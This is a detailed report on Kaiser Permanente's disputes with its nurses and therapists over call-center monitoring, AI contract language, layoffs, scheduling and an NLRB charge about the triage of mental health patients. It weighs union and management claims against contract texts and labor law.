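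The engineers attracted much less notice. They belong to Local 39 of the International Union of Operating Engineers and, like the nurses, were under contract. NUHW did not say in its announcement how many engineers would take part or why. They may have felt they owed other Kaiser workers a favor, because SEIU-UHW planned a one-day sympathy strike for Local 39 when it was on strike over its own contract in 2021.

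### The nurses' own dispute over AI and call monitoring

About 1,000 of CNA's 25,000 Kaiser nurses work in call centers, where they advise patients by phone and decide how urgently each patient needs care. They are registered nurses, so Kaiser has not treated their calls as it did the therapists' triage calls. They complain that software and managers rush them.

Seven current and former nurses described the system in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). They said managers routinely criticized nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counted toward a monthly performance score. Other software tried to predict each day whether a nurse was being unproductive or answering too slowly. Nurses used to have about 10 minutes after a call to finish their notes or recover from a difficult conversation,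 but they said they now typically had 30 seconds or less when the lines were busy.

Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, described a call with a suicidal man that lasted over an hour because she had to stay on the line until the police arrived. She knew the call would spoil her average for weeks. Another nurse, Pa Vue, lost points for repeating advice to a patient she feared had a heart problem. Sanchez had not seen Kaiser fire anyone over long calls, but she worried the pressure would drive nurses to quit or retire early.

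In the summer of 2024 Kaiser also began testing an AI tool that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' and patients' voices. Nurses organized a petition against it under the slogan "Trust nurses, not AI". One said the tool graded nurses wrongly "all the time". The test ended that November, though managers told the union they might bring the tool back.

Kaiser denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" and that people review whatever its call center tools produce. It would not discuss the empathy tool or provide a list of the AI systems it uses.

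The two accounts are partly compatible. Kaiser's denial covers only the average length of a nurse's calls, so it could be accurate even if managers question nurses about individual long calls or score them on efficiency in some other way. Only seven of the 1,000 nurses spoke to The Markup, and they included union representatives and people who would not give their names. But they agreed closely on the 15 minutes, and several had sat in on colleagues' evaluation meetings.

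There is much less evidence that patients have been harmed. The nurses do not find out what happens to callers after they hang up. CalMatters, the news organization that now includes The Markup, requested records from the state regulator in 2024 and found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. That is only mildly reassuring, because patients who received too little advice would rarely know that a time target was the reason. The evidence of strain on staff is better. The Markup cited a survey of call centers in four countries by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University. Workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. The survey cannot rule out that employers who adopt such tools were already more demanding.

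The empathy tool, the most clearly AI-based part of this dispute, was a test that ended 16 months before the strike. The nurses mostly describe pressure to keep calls short, which is older than modern AI. The Markup noted that Kaiser had faced criticism in 2002 for paying non-nurse call center workers bonuses for short calls.

Some hospital nurses object to Kaiser's use of cameras, instead of an employee sitting by the bed, to watch patients who are confused or likely to fall. If the patient tries to get up, a remote monitor alerts the staff, and a nurse may have to leave another patient to respond. Amy Scott-Slovick, a nurse at Walnut Creek, told Local News Matters that this was a way "to go cheaper". CNA had earlier stopped one such pilot program, according to The Markup. Kaiser has replaced at least part of a person's work with technology in these cases, though a camera with somebody watching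 the screen need not involve AI.

### The nurses' contract talks

The nurses' protests about AI began before the therapists' strike. On September 23, 2025, they picketed 22 Kaiser facilities over layoffs, back pay and untested technology, as CNA had announced in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses across California to hold informational pickets protesting layoffs, wage theft*. *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025) reports that dozens of nurses at the Los Angeles picket denounced layoffs in Northern California. In July 2026, a group traveled to Denver to protest at a conference where Kaiser's chief executive, Greg Adams, was due to speak, according to National Nurses United's *CNA press releases*.

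By then their own contract talks had begun. Kaiser and CNA met five times in July and scheduled six more sessions for August. Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026) called the first sessions constructive and listed their topics, including disaster preparedness, travel nurses and staffing ratios. The list did not include AI, perhaps because the two sides had not reached it yet, but CNA soon accused Kaiser of refusing to address its concerns about AI and staffing.

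The contract expired on August 31, and the next day nurses picketed at 22 sites again, to attract public attention without stopping work. The union wanted more nurses on each shift and "protections against untested and unregulated implementations" of AI, according to National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold informational pickets at 22 California hospitals*. Deb Capistrano, a San Francisco nurse, said that Kaiser should test new technology and include nurses in decisions about introducing it. Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, said in KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) that patients were "a lot sicker now" and did better when each nurse had fewer of them.

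Kaiser replied that a typical staff nurse in Northern California earned over $100 an hour and that 95 percent of CNA's nurses there stayed from one year to the next. In *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026), Kaiser said that its technology did not interfere with nurses' clinical judgment "or replace them in the delivery of patient care". It added that these principles were already in its contract with CNA, which it offered to share.

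That reply is awkward for Kaiser's position with the therapists. In April it had told them that putting restrictive language about technology in their contract was "not prudent or productive", because laws and technology change. Yet Kaiser said it had accepted similar principles for some 25,000 nurses, and it cited those principles as a reason for the nurses not to worry. The wording may differ in ways that matter, and Kaiser may see more room for automation in mental health screening than in nursing. But it can hardly argue that a general promise not to replace clinicians is unworkable.

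The nurses' experience also suggests that such contract language may not achieve much, since they had it and still protested about cameras and call monitoring. Their contract also requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but CNA told The Markup that the notices sometimes did not arrive. The union now asks its members to report any new system they come across.

Neither side appears to have announced a new contract by early October. On October 5, CNA celebrated an arbitrator's ruling in a separate dispute over a payroll error dating back to at least 2021. The union said Kaiser would have to pay more than 1,000 nurses a total that could reach tens of millions of dollars, according to KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026). Kaiser disputed the union's account of the case but said it would comply.

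## What the contract proposals say about AI, layoffs and scheduling

Kaiser's nurses had a contract article on new technology, but the Northern California therapists had none in their 2021 to 2025 agreement, NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*. The union asked for one in the first week of the talks, which began on July 8, 2025, and the two sides were still arguing about it when the therapists went on strike.

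Contract proposals show what each side wants to be free to do or wants to stop the other from doing, but they are weaker evidence of what either side plans to do. Negotiators often ask for more than they need so they have something to give up, and a company may want a power it doesn't expect to use.

### The talks up to the strike

Most of what Kaiser and NUHW settled was minor. In September 2025 they agreed on how to organize the contract's rules on transfers and promotions. They also extended the time associates have to get licensed from two and a half years to three, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Key proposals reintroduced at NUHW bargaining* (2025). Kaiser Permanente's *Final session of 2025 concludes with one tentative agreement* (2025) reports that in December they agreed on reimbursement for phone and internet costs. On January 29, 2026, Kaiser promised to give therapists its workplace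 violence policy, local safety plans and procedures for dealing with patients who pose a threat.

Kaiser Permanente (2025) told the therapists that on November 10 the two sides went through 19 unresolved items, with Kaiser owing answers on nine and NUHW on ten. On November 13, Kaiser announced that it was standing by its latest proposals on layoffs and technology. A table of both sides' positions that NUHW (2026) prepared for February 10 shows that they still disagreed on layoffs, technology, scheduling, outsourcing, pay and seniority. Kaiser also wanted, again, to end the union's right to hold sympathy strikes.

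Kaiser called its three proposals on the model of care, the patient ratio and the time between appointments essential to any deal. It last changed them on October 15, 2025, according to NUHW's *IBHS bargaining update April 24 2026* (2026). In April, Kaiser complained that the union had not meaningfully engaged with them. NUHW replied that Kaiser had assembled the proposals from existing contract articles, and that the union had revised its own proposals on those articles several times, most recently on February 27.

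Kaiser's earlier messages partly support the union. In *Progress continues in NUHW bargaining sessions* (September 2025), Kaiser acknowledged that NUHW had moved from its original position on the ratio and thanked it for dropping some redundant workload rules. By the 29th session, on March 12, neither side was moving much.

### What the Southern California clause binds Kaiser to

NUHW wanted Kaiser to agree to the same wording it had already accepted in Southern California. Article 29 of that contract, NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), covers new technology, which it defines to include AI. There, both sides "acknowledge that the purpose of utilizing new technology is not intended to replace" the therapists, "but to assist" them in providing safe, therapeutic and effective care.

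NUHW usually quotes this as "is not to replace but to assist", without the word "intended". The printed version is a little softer, and both are much weaker than a ban. Under a ban, Kaiser would promise not to lay off a therapist or leave a job unfilled because of new technology, but here it only agrees on what the technology is for. If Kaiser introduced an online questionnaire to shorten waiting times and later found that it needed fewer therapists for intake, it could argue that replacing them had never been the purpose, and the union would have to prove otherwise.

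Some other parts of the article are firmer. Kaiser must notify the union before introducing or changing technology that materially affects therapists' working conditions and practice. If the union asks, Kaiser must also bring in a regional committee on professional practice to ensure that it follows the article's principles. One principle is that technology "should support clinical decision making" and leave therapists free to assess each patient individually. The union could cite this against software that takes over part of an assessment. Kaiser also promises that new technology will not jeopardize anyone's license.

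NUHW could presumably take a violation of Article 29 to an arbitrator, because the article does not exclude any managers' decisions from the grievance and arbitration process, as other parts of the contract explicitly do for certain decisions. But the article gives the committee no veto, and Kaiser does not need the union's consent. NUHW overstated the protection in June 2026 when it told its members that the southern language "guarantees A.I. won't replace us".

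### Kaiser's counterproposal and its wish for flexibility

Kaiser first responded to the union's technology proposal on September 19, 2025. NUHW told members that the response would give Kaiser sole discretion to introduce any new technology, "even if the change would result in elimination of jobs". Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025) instead described the response as a commitment to "communicating and discussing" technology that materially affects therapists or the way they practice.

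Both descriptions could be accurate, since Kaiser can promise to discuss a new tool and still keep the right to decide alone. The most important question is whether Kaiser wrote that jobs might be eliminated or the union inferred it from the breadth of the clause. Neither side appears to have published the text. NUHW's February table said Kaiser wanted "flexibility to replace therapists with A.I.", which is surely the union's phrasing. In March, Kaiser complained that the union was "making assumptions" about the counterproposal, but it did not release the wording that could have corrected them.

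By November Kaiser was summarizing its proposal as one under which new technology "is intended to support clinicians in their work", as Sims and Smith put it. This is close to the southern sentence, which also states an intention. The main difference is that Kaiser's summary doesn't rule out replacement as a purpose. Union representatives interviewed for KQED's *Will AI Replace Your Therapist?* said managers told the union that they did not "intend" to lay off therapists because of the technology, but would not put this in the contract. Kaiser's refusal is odd, because a statement of intention is most of what the union was asking for.

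Kaiser says it should not accept restrictive language because laws and technology change. But it accepted the same language in its Southern California contract, which runs until September 2028, and it doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it won't do so in Northern California. It may want to keep the option of using AI more. It may also worry about how an arbitrator would read the clause during the northern dispute over triage, or it may be withholding the clause to trade for something else.

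The union emphasized Kaiser's reply that it wanted "flexibility" when therapists asked about layoffs. Kaiser often uses that word. In September 2025 it wanted flexibility to drop the patient ratio, in October to combine its own therapists with outside ones, and in March 2026 to "continually evolve" its model of care. The reply, if NUHW reported it correctly, may have been little more than habit, but it was still a poor way to reassure people who had asked whether they would keep their jobs.

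### Layoffs, severance and outside therapists

Kaiser responded to the accusation about layoffs by saying that the union was citing language that had been in its labor contracts "for decades". This is partly right, since the expired northern contract already lists layoffs among management's rights. If Kaiser reduces its workforce, it has to negotiate the effects on staff, give the union 60 days' notice and generally go by seniority. Laid-off staff have first claim on suitable vacancies at their facility for a year. These provisions do not distinguish layoffs caused by software from other layoffs. Kaiser therefore did not need a new layoff clause to replace therapists with AI, and the old contract would not have clearly stopped it.

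But Kaiser did propose new contract language for Northern California, under which outsourcing could eliminate its own clinicians' jobs. This was meant to replace a provision that sending patients to outside therapists to meet the legal limits on waiting times "will NOT result in the elimination" of those clinicians, according to NUHW's fact sheet for San Francisco's supervisors. Kaiser did not address this change in its answer about decades-old language.

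In October 2025 Kaiser Permanente said that an external provider saw about half of its patients, and that this helped it meet demand during a national shortage of therapists. Two weeks before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said that it needed to use this external network "without constraint", but a rule against outsourcing that eliminates therapists' jobs would limit that use.

In its strike notice, NUHW cited the fact that Kaiser's proposal "even details severance packages" as a sign of the company's intentions. The union had proposed severance too. In its February table, NUHW asked for three to seven months of pay and benefits depending on length of service, while Kaiser offered three months, or four for people with at least 20 years. The old contract's layoff article had no severance, so either proposal would have been better for a therapist who lost a job. The two sides disagreed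 mainly over whether Kaiser could lay off therapists because of outsourcing.

Kaiser combined these terms with a right to "determine or modify the behavioral health operating and clinical models of care" in its "sole discretion". NUHW considered this the worst of the three main proposals. The union argued that Kaiser currently has to bargain before it makes any substantial change in working conditions, but that sole discretion over the model of care would let it close departments or move work to unlicensed staff "or even AI" without bargaining. Kaiser had sounded different in August 2022, when its *KP-NUHW bargaining update, Aug. 12, 2022* (2022) said that a tentative agreement on the model of care would help therapists and managers work "collaboratively".

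This proposal probably matters more for AI than the one on technology. NUHW accuses Kaiser of changing triage without bargaining. If the contract gave Kaiser sole discretion over its clinical model, Kaiser could argue that it had the right to make another such change, whatever the contract said about the purpose of technology.

NUHW says in its fact sheet that Kaiser is demanding this power "for the first time". That may be true in Northern California, but the union accepted the same power in Southern California in 2025. Article 11 of the southern contract has the same title as Kaiser's northern proposal and includes the sole-discretion wording that the union now objects to. It lets Kaiser send patients to outside providers whenever Kaiser judges that this will improve their access or care, or meet their expectations. If this eliminates therapists' positions, Kaiser must give 60 days' notice,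 give those therapists preference for its open jobs, and offer them three months of severance if they waive legal claims. Once a year, Kaiser must also ask up to eight employees chosen by the union for their views on the model of care.

Each side wanted the northern contract to include the part of the southern contract that suited it. NUHW doesn't mention this when it asks why Kaiser won't repeat the AI sentence, and Kaiser, surprisingly, doesn't seem to have pointed it out in public during the northern talks. The two articles may well have been part of the same trade in 2025. Northern therapists had more to lose from such a trade because they were already protected against layoffs caused by outsourcing.

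The southern contract is mixed evidence about AI. It shows that Kaiser is willing to accept the sentence about replacement, and that the sentence does not prevent layoffs. Its terms on notice and severance apply when outside providers eliminate therapists' jobs, which suggests that Kaiser's negotiators had that kind of layoff in mind. The only reported wording that directly connects job losses to technology is in the unpublished counterproposal of September 2025, and that description of the wording comes only from the union.

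### More appointments from each therapist

Kaiser's scheduling proposals have less to do with AI. According to NUHW's table, in February Kaiser wanted to:

- let managers book patients into the time between appointments that the 2022 contract protected
- count required training and case consultation meetings as part of that time
- put new patients into appointments reserved for quick return visits
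- decide how therapists use the time when a patient doesn't show up.

NUHW said managers could then schedule seven or eight patients a day. That would be 35 to 40 a week, compared with 30 in Kaiser's 2022 sample schedule. Forty one-hour appointments would take up an entire 40-hour week. The union was describing the worst case, but when Kaiser offered in April to keep the 20 percent, it did not say whether managers could book patients into that time, which was the union's main fear.

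Kaiser defended dropping the ratio by citing a state law on follow-up appointments, in force since 2022, and its Southern California clinics, which already operated without a ratio. Sims and Smith wrote that a fixed ratio gets in the way because some patients need more individual therapy than others. NUHW offered to make the ratio more flexible for therapists who had too few return appointments, as long as there were at least five return appointments for each new one. It also wanted 90-minute first appointments for children, families and patients who need language assistance.

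These proposals are little evidence of whether Kaiser cannot hire enough therapists or hopes to manage with fewer, because an employer in either position would want each therapist to see more patients.

### The agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions

While Kaiser was refusing the sentence the therapists proposed, it reached a much longer agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other workers. Unlike NUHW, the Alliance belongs to a formal labor-management partnership with Kaiser that began in 1997.

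Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the negotiations, call the resulting agreement a landmark in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. They had reason to be sympathetic, since Kochan, a professor emeritus at the MIT Sloan School of Management, had presented ideas for such an agreement to both sides beforehand. They could attend the unions' private meetings but not management's, and both sides had the right to comment on a draft of the study. The study prints the whole agreement, so skeptical readers can check its assessment against the text. UNAC/UHCP (2026), the Alliance union whose four-week strike ended in February, also posted the text on the task force.

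Seventeen union representatives and 17 managers met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time. Wage talks later broke down, and in February 2026 Kaiser abandoned national bargaining with the Alliance. The parties kept the AI agreement and attached it to each union's local contract in March.

The agreement creates a national task force with five members from labor and five from management. The two sides intend it to include senior union and operations leaders, and executives with experience in technology. The task force hears about planned projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions, discusses problems and recommends how to develop and introduce the technology. It can take up worries about AI in hiring, performance reviews and discipline, but it cannot block anything. Kaiser's more than 3,500 small teams of frontline workers and managers will also get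 training and a clearer way to suggest uses for AI under the agreement.

The hardest argument was over when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say at "inception", when Kaiser is still deciding what problem it needs to solve and whether software would help. Managers replied that purchasing decisions were often confidential and scattered across the company, and some thought workers could realistically join only when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a tool. One manager warned that promising involvement at inception would lead to grievances because nobody could define it.

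The final text promises employees input into the technology's "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem, designing the solution, introducing it and evaluating it, but the word "may" means the text does not require input at any particular stage. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers said making one might not be feasible.

The agreement says that AI has to complement the judgment of clinicians and other skilled staff, and that people should check its results and be able to step in "as appropriate". Kochan and colleagues concede that this statement of values does not set clear, enforceable limits. The agreement does not promise that AI will not replace anyone. For job protection, it refers to the Employment and Income Security Agreement, one of the partnership's earliest achievements, which protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures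 or brings in new technology. The researchers heard little discussion of job security in the AI talks, which they attribute largely to this older agreement.

Kaiser must tell the unions, following local practice, about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. Discussing a change in the task force does not replace local notice and bargaining over its effects. NUHW feared it would lose that kind of bargaining under Kaiser's model-of-care proposal.

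### The committee Kaiser offered the therapists

Kaiser offered NUHW an AI committee on June 4, 2026, 11 weeks after the strike. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the therapists that Kaiser leaders, mental health clinicians and union representatives on the committee would provide "input and recommendations" on how Kaiser introduces and uses AI in mental health care. Kaiser called the committee comparable to those it had negotiated with its partnership unions.

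NUHW's *IBHS bargaining update June 4 2026* (2026) calls the proposed committee "toothless". The union says the committee would meet for an hour each quarter, include only a few union members and advise on technology that Kaiser had already chosen, and that Kaiser could ignore the advice. According to the union's fact sheet, Kaiser could also veto NUHW's appointees. Kaiser's description does not contradict any of this, but leaves out how often the committee would meet and how many seats the union would have. Neither side appears to have published the proposal.

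| | Southern California contract | Alliance agreement | Committee offered to NUHW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A regional practice committee takes part if the union asks | A task force with equal numbers from labor and management makes recommendations | Kaiser leaders, clinicians and union representatives make recommendations; an hour a quarter, according to NUHW |
| Union consent | Not required | Not required | Not required |
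| Notice | Before Kaiser introduces technology that materially affects therapists' work | Information about planned projects in two or more regions, and notice of AI that monitors performance | Not mentioned in either side's account |
| Job security | A statement that the purpose is not to replace therapists; outsourcing may still lead to layoffs | A separate agreement protects against layoffs caused by technology | None mentioned in either side's account |
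| Text | Public | Public | Known only from the two sides' descriptions |

Kaiser is right that all three arrangements are advisory. None gives workers a veto, and even the Alliance's unions, which have far more members than NUHW has at Kaiser, did not get one. But Alliance members still have their older protection against layoffs if their task force gives bad advice or Kaiser ignores its good advice. By either side's account, the therapists would have had only the committee, without that protection.

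NUHW also objected that the wording "further opens the door" to replacing clinicians, though it did not quote the passage it meant. It told Kaiser that it was not against AI and would welcome "a truly collaborative committee", but would not bargain over the details until Kaiser accepted the southern sentence. The union therefore rejected the offer without learning whether Kaiser would have agreed to equal numbers, longer meetings or an earlier say in which tools to buy.

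## The unfair labor practice charge behind the strike

NUHW based its strike on the charge that Kaiser had already given the therapists' triage calls to telephone service representatives without bargaining first, whereas Kaiser's contract proposals were about what it could do in the future.

The charge is about who does triage, not about AI itself. In its July 2026 letter to health regulators, NUHW (2026) connected the charge to the telephone system and did not mention it when describing the E-visit. The legal question would be the same if the telephone representatives had worked from a paper script without software.

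The union says it formally asked to bargain over the new system and asked Kaiser several times for information about the work it was giving the telephone representatives. In July 2025, NUHW (2025) wrote that it had been trying for 18 months and that Kaiser had refused to bargain or hand over the scripts. Whistleblowers gave the union photographs of the scripts instead. A year later, by the union's account, Kaiser had still not answered. The strike announcements mention only the overhaul of triage, so it is unclear whether the charge also accuses Kaiser of withholding information.

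Kaiser Permanente does not seem to have answered the charge in public, and did not mention it in its March 16 message. It has come closest to a defense by describing the telephone representatives as clerical staff who make appointments. If that is all they do, Kaiser can argue that it never assigned them triage. Its silence is not an admission, because an employer does not have to file a formal answer unless the government decides to prosecute the charge.

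### The charge on the federal docket

NUHW's strike announcements gave no case number or filing date for the charge. The union had filed it by the time its members finished voting on February 21, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *31,000 Kaiser workers end strike, mental health clinicians back walkout*. Writing to regulators in July 2025, the union listed its efforts to engage Kaiser over triage without mentioning a labor charge. In July 2026 it added the charge to much the same list, so it probably filed in the second half of 2025 or early in 2026.

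The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) lists at least four charges from recent years in which NUHW accused Kaiser's Northern California medical group of unilaterally changing working conditions. None is a good match for the charge behind the strike.

| NUHW filed | Allegation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2023 | Unilateral change or breach of contract | Left to arbitration in September 2023; still open in January 2026 |
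| August 23, 2024 | Unilateral change or breach of contract | Left to arbitration in May 2025; withdrawn in August 2025 |
| March 24, 2026 | Unilateral change or breach of contract | Open in May 2026 |
| May 1, 2026 | The same, plus refusal to bargain or bargaining in bad faith | Open in May 2026 |

The oldest charge, listed in NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2023), predates the new triage system, though the union could have been objecting to plans for it. The union withdrew the second charge, listed in NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group, Inc. (TPMG)* (2024), seven months before the strike. It filed the third six days after the strike, according to NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2026), and the fourth in May, according to another NLRB docket page with the same title.

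The docket lists only standard categories of allegation, so any of the four charges might concern triage or something else. Anyone who wants to read a charge has to request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The strike charge may well be a fifth case, and its exact date and current status are unclear.

In July 2026, NUHW made the charge's status slightly unclear by writing that it had filed an unfair labor practice "complaint". Under labor law, a union files a charge, and the NLRB's prosecutors issue a complaint if they find that the charge has merit. NUHW has not announced that they issued a complaint in this case.

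### Whether Kaiser had to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks this duty if it changes one of these while the union still wants to negotiate about it, even if the employer is otherwise bargaining in good faith. The employer generally has to give notice and then bargain until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it may put its last proposal into effect without the union's consent, unless the change would alter a contract that is still in force.

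The change also has to be substantial. A new form for booking appointments would probably not qualify, but giving employees' work to people outside their bargaining unit can. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court required a manufacturer to bargain before it replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. Employers have more freedom to make decisions about the basic direction of the business, such as closing part of it, but they must still bargain over the effects on their staff.

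NUHW has a reasonable case on this point. Kaiser had hired therapists specifically for triage, and the union says the telephone representatives now ask callers about thoughts of self-harm and decide who gets an urgent appointment.

Kaiser could reply that it was deciding how to deliver care, and that therapists were not harmed. It reports laying off no therapists, and licensed therapists still staff a regional center that takes calls from the patients who seem most at risk. The NLRB has sometimes excused employers who moved work without significantly harming the people who used to do it, so Kaiser's total number of therapists matters less than whether its triage clinicians lost pay, hours or jobs they preferred.

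The union's complaint about unanswered requests depends on an employer's related duty to give a union the information it needs to represent its members. Because the telephone representatives are not in the therapists' bargaining unit, NUHW would have to show why it needed information about their work. Evidence that the representatives had taken over its members' duties should be enough.

In February 2023, the NLRB ordered Kaiser's medical group to stop "failing and refusing to furnish" relevant information to NUHW, or unreasonably delaying it. The medical group then opposed the order in a federal appeals court, according to the court's memorandum on Leagle. That earlier case involved other requests, so it doesn't prove anything about triage, but it makes the union's account of being ignored easier to believe.

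### The six-month limit

The biggest weakness in the charge is probably its timing. A union has to file and serve a charge within six months of the conduct it objects to. The six months start when the union has clear notice of the change, and they don't restart because the change remains in effect.

Kaiser introduced the new telephone system in January 2024, so the deadline to challenge it would ordinarily have been around July 2024. NUHW would have difficulty arguing that it didn't know about the change, because it says it had been asking Kaiser to bargain since about the beginning. If NUHW filed the strike charge after July 2025, as its letters suggest, the charge came at least a year too late to challenge the original change. Even the August 2024 charge, if it was about triage, would have been about a month late.

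But Kaiser made the change in stages. According to NUHW's 2025 letter, the call center at first took only new patients' calls. Kaiser added calls from returning patients in February 2025, and in April it began letting telephone representatives book urgent appointments within 48 hours. The union could argue that each step was a new change with its own six-month filing period, which would have given it until about August 2025 to challenge the February step and October to challenge the April one.

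The April step is the stronger basis for the union's charge, because deciding that a patient is at risk but can safely wait two days is closer to clinical judgment than rescheduling an appointment is. Kaiser would presumably answer that both steps only extended a system the union had failed to challenge in time.

The October deadline fell during a federal government shutdown that closed the NLRB until November 13, 2025. The agency extended most of its deadlines by the length of the closure but said it could not extend the deadline for new charges. If NUHW waited for the agency to reopen, it probably lost the chance to challenge the April step as well.

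The union has two other ways around the limit. It could argue that Kaiser's refusal to answer questions kept it from learning how much triage the telephone representatives were doing. This argument gets weaker after July 2025, when the union sent regulators a detailed account of the system, with photographs of the scripts. The union could also rely on the refusals, because a new refusal to provide information can be a separate violation with its own deadline, so a charge about information might be timely even if a charge about the overhaul is too late.

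The limit can stop a case only if Kaiser raises it as a defense, which its lawyers would probably do.

### The old contract as a defense

Even a timely charge could fail if the union had already agreed to let Kaiser make such changes. Union contracts usually have a management rights article listing decisions the employer may make alone. The therapists' old contract ran until the end of September 2025, so it was in effect for all the changes to telephone triage that NUHW described in its 2025 letter.

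The NLRB's standard for how specific a contract's management-rights article must be has changed with the board's membership. Under the traditional test, a union gives up its right to bargain over a subject only if it does so clearly and unmistakably, and a clause giving management a general right to run the business is rarely enough. In 2019 the NLRB adopted a test that favors employers, under which an employer can make a change without bargaining if the change falls within the scope of what the contract lets management do. The board returned to the traditional test in December 2024. Broad wording about directing the work or assigning duties could protect Kaiser under the 2019 test but not under the traditional one.

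In the contract talks, Kaiser asked for "sole discretion" to change its clinical model of care. NUHW can argue that Kaiser wouldn't have needed to ask if the old contract had plainly given it that power. This argument isn't conclusive, because employers also propose clearer wording to avoid disputes over rights they think they already have. But NUHW can point out that Kaiser had made this kind of change about two years before asking for the power to make it.

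### From a charge to a ruling

An NLRB regional office investigates a charge by taking statements and asking the employer for its side. If the office finds no merit, it dismisses the charge or the union withdraws it. If it finds merit, it seeks a settlement and, if that fails, issues a complaint, which leads to a trial before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the NLRB's members in Washington, and then to a federal appeals court.

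The regional office can also put a charge on hold while the two sides take the dispute to an arbitrator under their contract. According to an NLRB judge's summary, the conditions for doing so include a long and productive bargaining relationship, an arbitration clause that clearly covers the dispute, and an employer willing to arbitrate. The office did this with NUHW's charges of 2023 and 2024. It dismissed the 2023 charge on September 17, 2025, but revoked the dismissal the next day.

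These charges take a long time to resolve. The union filed its charge about withheld information in February 2021, and the appeals court did not rule until April 2024, according to NLRB's *The Permanente Medical Group Inc., Northern California Region* (2021). In another California health care case, a judge's decision came about two years after a doctors' union first filed charges, according to *Centers for Family Medicine, GP and Healthcare Partners Medical Group, P.C* (Laws, 2026). The therapists could not have expected a ruling on triage before they struck or settled their contract.

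If NUHW won, the NLRB could order Kaiser to bargain. The usual remedy for a unilateral change also includes restoring the old arrangement if the union asks. Therapists might then get the triage calls back, at least until the two sides had finished bargaining. That would be a bigger practical gain than the sentence on AI that the union wanted in its contract. But the NLRB would decide only whether Kaiser skipped a required negotiation, not whether the new screening is safe.

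### What the label protected

American employers generally may not fire people for taking part in a lawful strike, but they may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over pay or other contract terms. Strikers who have been replaced then have to wait for a vacancy. If the strike is over an unfair labor practice, the employer must take strikers back once they offer unconditionally to return, even if it has to let their replacements go.

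Two months before the therapists' strike, another Kaiser union, UNAC/UHCP, gave its members the same explanation. Its *STRIKE FAQ 2026 FINAL* (2026) says that an unfair labor practice strike "protects our right to return to our current position and not be replaced". When its own strike ended, the union added that Kaiser had up to five days to bring people back and might face penalties if it took longer.

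Whatever a walkout is called, strikers have this protection only if the employer actually broke the law and the violation was at least part of the reason for the strike. The therapists would easily meet the second condition if the charge held up, because a strike can also be about layoffs, scheduling and AI without losing its protected status. The first condition is riskier. A sincere but mistaken belief that Kaiser acted illegally would not be enough, and a charge that failed because it was filed too late probably would not protect the strikers either. They would find out whether they had been protected only long after they had gone back to work.

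This risk was small in a one-day strike, because Kaiser could hardly have recruited permanent replacements for up to 2,400 licensed therapists in 24 hours, particularly when it was complaining of a national shortage. The unfair labor practice label was probably more useful for reassuring members who were nervous about striking and for telling the public that Kaiser had broken the law. UNAC/UHCP also used the label for a four-week strike in which wages and pensions were among the main issues, so it is weak evidence that triage mattered most to the therapists.

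The therapists had ratified a new four-year contract by November 2026, according to NUHW's *News & Updates*. A new contract does not end a pending charge, but unions often agree to withdraw charges as part of a settlement. NUHW does not appear to have announced what happened to this charge.

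## How Kaiser screens new mental health patients

The labor charge was about who first assesses new patients. NUHW has described Kaiser's current screening methods in three complaints to the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans. It filed two in 2025 and one in July 2026. The union included photographs of telephone scripts, Kaiser's training slides and screenshots of the E-visit. Kaiser rejects the union's conclusions but doesn't appear to have said that any of this material is fake.

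### Licensed triage clinicians

Under the old system, a licensed therapist assessed each new patient in a phone call of 10 to 15 minutes. A clerk with a script could ask some of the same questions, but a therapist could also notice an incomplete answer and follow up. NUHW says this was especially important with children, who rarely tell their parents that they are depressed or thinking about suicide. The therapist would ask the parents about changes in the child's sleep, appetite and activity, which the parents might not have thought to mention.

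Triage clinicians also explained the online questionnaire that Kaiser requires before a first appointment. If Kaiser was referring a patient to an outside therapist, the clinicians told the patient how to start treatment there.

Even when licensed therapists screened patients by phone, treatment was often slow. KFF Health News' *Despite Quick Fixes, Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Care Still Lags* described an earlier program, Connect 2 Care, in which therapists at call centers in Livermore and San Leandro did first intakes by phone. Patients spoke to that therapist only once and then often waited four to eight weeks to see another, who had to assess them again. Therapists complained at the time that the program did more for Kaiser's records than for patients. The union now similarly complains that the new system makes patients tell their story twice.

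Licensed clinicians still do some of Kaiser's triage. Therapists staff its Regional Triage Center, which takes the most worrying calls, and a licensed clinician sees people who walk into a clinic without an appointment. Romeo reported that Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, still handles almost two dozen triage calls on a typical day. But new patients who phone no longer reach a triage clinician first. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, who had done triage since 2019, told NPR that Kaiser moved her to other duties in May 2025 (*AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*).

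### Telephone representatives and their script

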